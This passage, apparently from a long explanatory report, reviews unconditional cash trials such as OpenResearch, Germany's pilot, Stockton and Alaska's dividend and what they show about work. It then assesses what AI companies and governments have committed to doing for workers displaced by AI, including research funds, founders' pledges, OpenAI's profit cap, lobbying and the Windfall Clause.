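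The gap in employment widened over the trial, then narrowed as the payments neared their end. In the wage records, the gap was smaller still after the payments stopped, and no longer statistically significant. In July 2026 the team posted a plan to test whether the effects lasted, using surveys and official records up to March 2026 (Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, AEA RCT Registry, 2026).

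### Germany, Stockton and Alaska

The German trial paid 122 people €1,200 a month from June 2021 to May 2024. About 140,000 private donors funded it, according to the *Basic Income Pilot Project* page of DIW Berlin, the institute that led the research. More than two million people applied, DW reported. The recipients were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month.

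Recipients and the comparison group both worked about 40 hours a week on average. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people had a job, a small, statistically insignificant shift towards part-time work, and a slight rise in training and education. If the part-time shift was real, it cost the state about 7.5 percent of the payment in lost revenue. The loss in the American trial was about 4 percent, even though Americans cut back their work more, because low-paid Americans pay little tax on each extra dollar. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues) reported that the 107 recipients analysed had better mental health and saved about a third of the money.

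Stockton's trial paid 131 residents of lower-income neighbourhoods $500 a month from February 2019 to January 2021 and compared them with 200 others, according to *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023). In the first year, the share of recipients with full-time work rose from 28 to 40 percent, compared with a rise from 32 to 37 percent in the comparison group. Recipients' incomes also varied less from month to month, and their mental health improved before the pandemic.

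Outside of trials, Alaska has paid nearly all residents a yearly dividend from the returns on its oil fund since 1982. The payment is around $2,000 a person, according to *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?* (Peck, 2023). In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) estimated what would have happened without the dividend by building a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted mix of other states whose labour markets had resembled Alaska's before 1982. They found that the dividend had no effect on employment but raised the share of people in part-time work by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent.

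| Programme | Recipients | Amount per month | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 | 3 years | 4.1 points fewer with a job |
| Germany | 122 people living alone, mostly on modest pay | €1,200 | 3 years | None detected |
| Stockton | 131 people in lower-income areas | $500 | 2 years | Full-time work up 7 points more than in the comparison group, after one year |
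| Alameda, California | 150 people on low incomes | $1,000 | 2 years | Similar hours, with less full-time and more part-time work |
| Alaska | Nearly every resident | About $170 | Since 1982 | No change in employment, more part-time work |

The Alameda results come from the City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026).

### Why the results on work differ

Much of the disagreement may be due to chance. If nine in ten of the Germans in the comparison group had jobs, chance could move the recipients' employment rate by about 6 percentage points in either direction. The researchers' methods reduce that margin somewhat, but the study could still miss a 4-point fall like the one OpenResearch found. The Stockton result reflects a difference of about nine people. In groups the size of Stockton's, chance can produce a gap of 11 points, so a gap of 7 is weak evidence that the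 money helped anyone find a job.

Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025 in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a review for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In the 30 randomised trials that published employment results, the payments raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points. This is a simple average, so a trial of 100 people counts as much as one of 1,000. Corinth and Mayhew also look separately at the four trials with 500 or more recipients.

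Relative to people's pay, the German payment was larger than OpenResearch's, yet the Germans barely changed how much they worked. A better explanation than payment size is that the Germans mostly had steady full-time jobs, which are risky to give up for a payment that lasts three years. In the American trial, participants with a college degree and those in their thirties also changed little, and most of the reduction came from people in their twenties and those without a degree. But American participants who started above the poverty line cut their earnings more than poorer ones did, which suggests that earnings should have fallen more in Germany. The German volunteers had also applied to a well-publicised basic income project, and some may have wanted it to succeed.

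Results also depend on how researchers measure work. The Stockton study relied on surveys, and in the OpenResearch trial, surveys showed a much smaller fall in work than employers' records did.

Alaska differs because nearly everyone gets the money. Equitable Growth's *How does unconditional cash affect the labor market?* points out that studies of payments to a few people may not predict how a universal payment affects the labour market as a whole. When a whole state has more to spend, shops and restaurants need more staff, which can offset any reduction in people's willingness to work. In support of this, Jones and Marinescu found that employment did better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that compete with firms elsewhere. But Alaska's money comes from oil, so the state did not have to raise taxes on wages to pay it.

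In low- and middle-income countries, by contrast, people given cash worked more on average, according to a review of 72 programmes whose summary is reproduced in Knight (2026), *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*. A likely reason is that many of them work for themselves and can use the cash to buy tools, stock or animals. That is encouraging for countries like Kenya, but a call-centre worker in Nairobi who loses a job to AI may not have a business to expand.

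### What the trials can say about losing work to AI

None of the participants in these trials were chosen because a machine had taken their jobs. The 52-year-old office worker was too old and too well paid to join the OpenResearch trial. Its participants received $1,000 a month on top of whatever they earned, but for someone who has just lost a $60,000 salary, the same payment would replace a fifth of it.

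The results weaken the claim that unconditional cash makes people idle. In one trial, most recipients kept working, and recipients were more likely than the comparison group to look for a job. This does not fit Marc Andreessen's warning that basic income would turn people into "zoo animals." Vivalt and colleagues also report that recipients came to value work more and to think less well of people who do not work.

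For displaced workers, the comparison with unemployment insurance may be the most useful result. Someone who had earned $21,000 a year would normally get about $200 a week in benefits in Illinois or Texas, close to what the trial paid. Yet the trial increased time out of work by less than research on unemployment benefits would predict, probably because those benefits stop when someone takes a job, while the trial's payments continued. Cash that people keep after they find work could therefore delay their return to work less than longer unemployment insurance would, though it would cost more because it also goes to people with jobs.

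These results could change with the job market. The OpenResearch payments reduced work more in Texas, where employment was growing faster, than in Illinois. This may be because people leave a job more readily when they expect to find another. If AI made jobs scarce, people who had one might hold on to it.

Participants also knew when the money would stop. Someone with a payment for life has less reason to stay in touch with employers, so a permanent payment could reduce work by more. The trials also paid far less than the sums Elon Musk describes as a "universal high income". The closest evidence comes from lottery winners, who cut back on work less than OpenResearch's participants by some estimates and more by others.

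Donors paid for the trials, so nobody's taxes went up. A payment of $12,000 to every adult would move roughly $1.2 trillion a year from richer to poorer households. If the households that gained cut their earnings by 28 cents for each dollar they gained, as in the OpenResearch trial, they would earn about $340 billion less, or 1 percent of GDP. No trial has included the households that would pay. They would have less money, which might make them work more, but they would also keep less of each extra dollar they earned, which might make them work less.

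The study by Vivalt and colleagues also can't show how a national program would affect prices. Its thousand recipients, spread over 19 counties, were too few to push up rents, but payments to 267 million adults could. Vivalt and colleagues say that understanding such effects on the whole economy would take further research.

### How people have used the results

Advocates often claim more than the evidence supports. In March 2021, while Congress was debating pandemic relief, Bautista and McConville (2021) wrote in a University of Pennsylvania news release, *Guaranteed Income Increases Employment, Improves Financial and Physical Health*, that Stockton's payments "drastically" improved job prospects. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, helped fund the Stockton trial, according to KQED's *Like being able to breathe*. In September 2026 the group concluded in *Cash Works. So Do Its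 Recipients* (2026) that cash strengthens employment. Its review covered more than 40 pilots, some without random assignment, and counted the share in which full-time work rose, so several tiny pilots can outweigh OpenResearch's trial with its 1,000 recipients.

Supporters have made similar use of the German trial. WU Vienna, a university that took part, announced that it "debunks" the stereotype of lazy free riders, and BIEN described it as showing no reduction in work effort. The researchers did not detect a reduction among about a hundred people, which is weaker evidence than showing there was none. In CNN's report, Rahimi noted that Musk said in 2018 that universal income would be necessary "if AI takes over most human jobs". The German recipients had jobs and mostly kept them, so the trial does not show how people would live on a basic income without work.

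Opponents overreach too, as in the title of AEI's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026). OpenResearch's recipients looked for jobs more as the payments neared their end, and the employment gap then shrank. South Dakota, Idaho, Iowa and Arkansas have banned local guaranteed income programmes, arguing that they waste money and deter work, according to United for Impact's *8-year study on guaranteed income programs publishes findings*. The trials partly support the second argument, but the effect on work is modest. Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the OpenResearch study, called cash "an imprecise instrument if you want to move the same outcome for everyone" in the same article.

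California's 2021–22 budget backed five pilots for low-income people at a turning point in their lives, such as pregnancy, according to the AEA RCT Registry. South Korea is expanding its rural payments before the evaluation of its pilot has finished.

Altman now prefers shared ownership to fixed cash, but the OpenResearch trial can't show which is better because nobody in it received shares. OpenResearch did not present the study as a policy recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food, rent*. Mureithi still cited its findings in the debate over Altman's and Musk's plans in November 2026.

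In October, Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) discussed pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. A reporter who followed some of the recipients said they spent the money on small things that made "all the difference" to their lives. OpenResearch's recipients were happier after one year too, but pilots that end after a year, like those in the Bay Area, cannot show whether the feeling lasts.

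## What have companies and governments bound themselves to do?

No AI company has bound itself to pay people who lose work to AI, and no national government appears to have passed a law to pay them for that reason. Companies have promised money for research, training and charity. Governments have mostly funded training, and South Korea has set up its chip windfall fund. The table lists the kinds of commitment from least to most binding.

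| Commitment | Example | Who could enforce it | Income for displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research money | Anthropic's $200 million fund | Grant recipients, once they have a contract | Only for people in a trial |
| Personal pledge | Anthropic's founders giving away 80 percent of their wealth | Usually nobody, unless it becomes a contract | Not specified |
| Corporate rule | The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | The foundation's directors and state attorneys general | None required |
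| Budget | South Korea's chip windfall fund | Parliament | None |
| Law | Unemployment insurance | The person claiming it | Yes, whatever caused the layoff |

### Money for research and training

When Anthropic published Amodei's essay in June 2026, it said it was "willing to help fund" the responses it recommends, including some that private firms don't usually pay for. It did not say how much it would pay or when. The only new sums it announced were $200 million for research and $150 million for a fellowship programme.

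The research fund is much larger than Anthropic's earlier programme, which offered awards of $10,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) plans projects of $5 million to $30 million in five areas: AI in the workplace, retraining, income support, ownership stakes and public investment. The income support projects could include unconditional payments that last longer than past pilots and are large enough to live on. Anthropic also suggests a "fire drill", in which a state would quickly expand some of its training programmes to see whether they could handle mass job losses.

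If Anthropic split the money equally, income support would get $40 million, which could fund one good study. OpenResearch paid about that much to the 3,000 participants in its trial. Anthropic named no recipients when it published the agenda in July and does not appear to have announced any since.

The $150 million pays for Claude Corps, which will place 1,000 people in non-profits for a year to help the organisations use Anthropic's AI. Each fellow earns $85,000, so salaries total $85 million, leaving $65 million for benefits, training and other costs. The first 100 were due to start in October 2026. Anthropic says applicants must have less than two years of full-time work experience, which excludes the 52-year-old office worker. The programme reaches young people whom employers have stopped hiring, but only in small numbers.

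Claude Corps also teaches hundreds of organisations to use Anthropic's product. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) quotes the objection that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". The Next Web reports that sceptics see the programme as a way to distribute Claude, and puts its cost at less than 0.02 percent of Anthropic's valuation.

OpenAI's research funding is far smaller. In August 2026, it awarded $1 million, an average of about $71,000 per project, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, to 14 projects chosen from more than 400 responses. In one of the more original projects, the Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank, will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes, without requiring workers to prove that AI caused their own layoff. Several of the other projects concern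 biological security, hospitals or mathematics. The Windfall Trust and the Tax Foundation, which both comment on AI companies' economic plans, also received awards, so their future comments on OpenAI deserve a little more scrutiny.

*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* puts the company's annualised revenue in April at $25 billion. That is about $1 million every 20 minutes. The commentary also compares the credits to a coupon for OpenAI's own store.

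### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised far more than the company has. In January 2026 they pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and Amodei explained that he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", according to Fortune (2026). Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, so the pledge would be worth about $21 billion. If the founders' stakes have since grown in line with Anthropic's valuation, which rose from $183 billion to $965 billion, the pledge is now worth roughly $100 billion.

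A charity that held $100 billion and paid out 4 percent a year could give $12,000 each to about 330,000 people. That is a ninth of the 3 million Americans out of work because of AI in Dynan and colleagues' milder scenario. But Amodei's essay does not name the recipients or set a date, and the founders could reasonably prefer to spend the money on disease or AI safety. Anthropic's October filing to sell shares lets the founders give away their equity to fulfill the pledge without losing their joint vote.

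Voluntary promises by AI companies have failed before. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control future AI systems. The team received 1 to 2 percent before the company dissolved it, according to *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026).

### OpenAI's profit cap and its foundation

OpenAI used to have a rule that would have sent its largest profits to a non-profit. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it limited what investors could earn, with the first investors capped at 100 times what they put in. Anything above the limits would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI thought that advanced AI might earn far more than the company owed its investors. In March 2023, *The New York Times* described Altman's grand idea as capturing much of the world's wealth through AI and then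 redistributing it. OpenAI never set out how the non-profit would redistribute the money, and no household had a claim on it.

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. It had explained that May that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but no longer did with many strong competitors. Competition does make enormous profits less likely, but investors would have had little reason to care about the cap if they had thought such profits very unlikely. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had reserved the right to invest billions less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

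In exchange, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company. It will also get more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Whether the public gained from the exchange depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. OpenAI never published the total of its caps, so the table uses an assumed total of $1 trillion. The table also leaves out the possible extra shares.

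| Total that OpenAI ever pays out | Non-profit's share under the cap | Non-profit's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $850 billion | Nothing | $221 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the new arrangement is better for the non-profit until payouts reach about $1.35 trillion, and worse after that. The cap would have paid the non-profit most if a few AI companies earned a large part of everyone's income, which is the world Altman describes when he argues for shared ownership.

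The foundation's stake was still worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes *The New York Times*. About $27 billion of that was rights to further shares. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

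Little of this money seems to be going to income support. In May 2026 the foundation committed an initial $250 million to measuring AI's economic effects, helping workers through the transition and testing ways to share the gains. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba list wage insurance, easier access to unemployment benefits and public wealth funds among the ideas the foundation might support, and promise the first projects later that year. In October the foundation gave $50 million to 163 non-profits for community services, the arts and local journalism, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Grantees can use any company's AI or none, unlike the hosts of Claude Corps fellows. A separate $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation will help cities use AI in public services. A much larger commitment, $25 billion announced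 in October 2025, is for health and protection against AI's dangers.

American private foundations must generally spend about 5 percent of their investment assets each year. This rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is not a private foundation. If it did, the foundation would have to spend about $8.4 billion a year, enough to give 700,000 people $12,000 each. It would probably have to sell shares to raise the cash.

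Neither the foundation's stake nor the company's legal form gives a displaced worker any rights. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. In Delaware, where both are registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. The 52-year-old replaced by software could not sue either company for selling it. Elon Musk's xAI had a similar status in Nevada but had dropped it by May 2024.

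### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

None of these four companies appears to have committed money to income for displaced workers. In July 2025, Microsoft promised more than $4 billion over five years in cash and technology for schools, colleges and non-profits. In August, Google promised $1 billion over three years for AI training and tools at American universities and non-profits. Both totals include the company's own software, which costs it less than the stated price. Musk wants the federal government to send the cheques, and xAI has offered nothing towards them.

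### What governments have enacted

The table includes only measures that governments have adopted or funded at least partly because of AI or automation. It leaves out Trump Accounts, Ireland's payments to artists and the Marshall Islands' dividend, which have other purposes.

| Government | Adopted or funded | Income for people who lose work to AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Instructions to use existing funds for retraining | None |
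| South Korea | Chip windfall fund, free AI services | None |
| Britain | Free AI training, for up to 10 million people by 2030 | None |
| Germany | No tax or payment | None |
| China | Plans for training and for assessing risks to jobs | None beyond existing severance pay and benefits |
| India, Kenya, Philippines | National AI strategies or skills programmes | None |
| European Union | Displaced workers' fund, which covers automation | Temporary allowances, mostly linked to training or job searches |

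The European Union's Globalisation Adjustment Fund is the closest any law comes to a commitment to support workers who lose jobs to machines. It began in 2007 as aid for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, and since 2021 its rules have also listed digitisation and automation as qualifying causes. A member state applies after a large layoff, usually of at least 200 people, and the fund pays most of the cost of retraining and job-search help. It can also cover allowances while people train or look for work, but it does not replace ordinary unemployment benefits.

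Since a budget cut in 2024, the fund can spend only about €35 million a year across the EU. Under Andrea Nahles's estimate, roughly 53,000 Germans a year would lose their jobs to AI. If all the money went to them, each would get about €660. The fund's threshold also misses firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave.

Older laws that do not mention AI protect displaced workers far better. A 52-year-old German can collect about €28,500 over 15 months without having to say why the job disappeared. The lack of AI-specific payments therefore matters less in Germany than in the United States, and less in Washington state than in Alabama.

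### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI and Anthropic support higher taxes on capital in principle, but their lobbying records don't show whether they have asked Congress for them, because companies must report which bills and subjects they lobbied on but not which side they took. Each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with about $26 million for Meta.

In a public request in October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, AI server makers and electricity grid equipment. If the whole cost of a $10 billion data centre qualified, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion. Six months later, OpenAI's policy paper suggested relying more on taxes on capital, but it didn't propose a rate. A government could sensibly do both, by subsidising construction now and taxing the profits later.

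The industry's largest campaign spending has been on AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged, opposes what it calls a patchwork of state AI laws. Its main backers are Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million together with his wife. The couple's personal donation is 25 times what OpenAI spent on its policy grants. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Neither group was set up to campaign for income support.

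Some technology billionaires have spent money on tax campaigns. According to Axios, California unions gathered more than 1.5 million signatures for a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires to pay for health care, education and food aid. Press reports in early 2026 said that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had given $20 million to a group set up to counter the proposal. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he was "perfectly fine" with the tax.

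### Are the proposals public relations?

Salvaggio calls OpenAI's April paper a "policymercial", or marketing copy presented as policy, and points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's timing invites the same suspicion. It filed confidentially for a share sale on 1 June 2026, according to *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026), and published its economic framework nine days later.

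The timing is weak evidence, because both chief executives discussed basic income long before any share sale, Altman in 2016 and Amodei in 2024. It is also unclear whether investors like this kind of talk. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to value its shares less. Proposals to tax AI companies or slow the replacement of workers would reduce Anthropic's profits if governments adopted them. But a warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs also gives investors a sense of how large the market might be.

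There is better evidence that OpenAI's lobbying on safety rules has differed from its public positions. Salvaggio compares the April paper with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required outside audits of the most advanced models, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The bill would also have created a public computing cluster, which resembles the paper's "Right to AI". OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio allows for a more sympathetic reading, that the company objected to a state setting the rules or to the bill's details. He also says OpenAI pushed to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act.

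This history bears on income support only indirectly, since Congress has never voted on a tax on AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged many of the April proposals politically implausible for now, which also explains why they were easy to endorse. Supporting a particular tax will have real consequences once a committee schedules a vote on it.

A policy adopted out of self-interest can still be good. Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance and old-age pensions in Germany in the 1880s partly to draw workers away from the socialists, but he put both programmes into law, and they outlasted him. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* argues that organised labour forced employers to accept the American programmes of the 1930s, which OpenAI's paper cites as a model. Those programmes followed decades of strikes in which companies' guards, police and soldiers killed workers.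 On that view, workshops and grants will not produce a comparable settlement.

### Can one company pay?

The companies reply that these decisions belong to legislatures. OpenAI wrote in August that technology companies should not make them alone, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that "democracies need to decide how AI is deployed", according to Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. Anthropic wants any limits on the pace of job losses to apply to every firm.

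Paying $12,000 a year to the 3 million people in the milder scenario would cost $36 billion, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue in April. A company that tried to pay this alone would have to raise its prices or cut its research, and customers could switch to a rival that paid nothing. Few people would also want a private company to decide who counts as displaced.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that companies sign contracts to give away a rising share of any profits that are very large relative to the world economy. In its illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on yearly profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, and 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent of output.

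World output is about $120 trillion, so the promise would require no payment from a company with $100 billion of profit. A company with $2 trillion of profit, far more than any has ever earned in a year, would pay about $171 billion. That would cover $12,000 for each of the 14 million people out of work in Dynan and colleagues' harsher scenario. The promise would cost almost nothing to make today and would not put the company at a disadvantage unless it had won an enormous market. No leading AI company is known to have signed such a promise.
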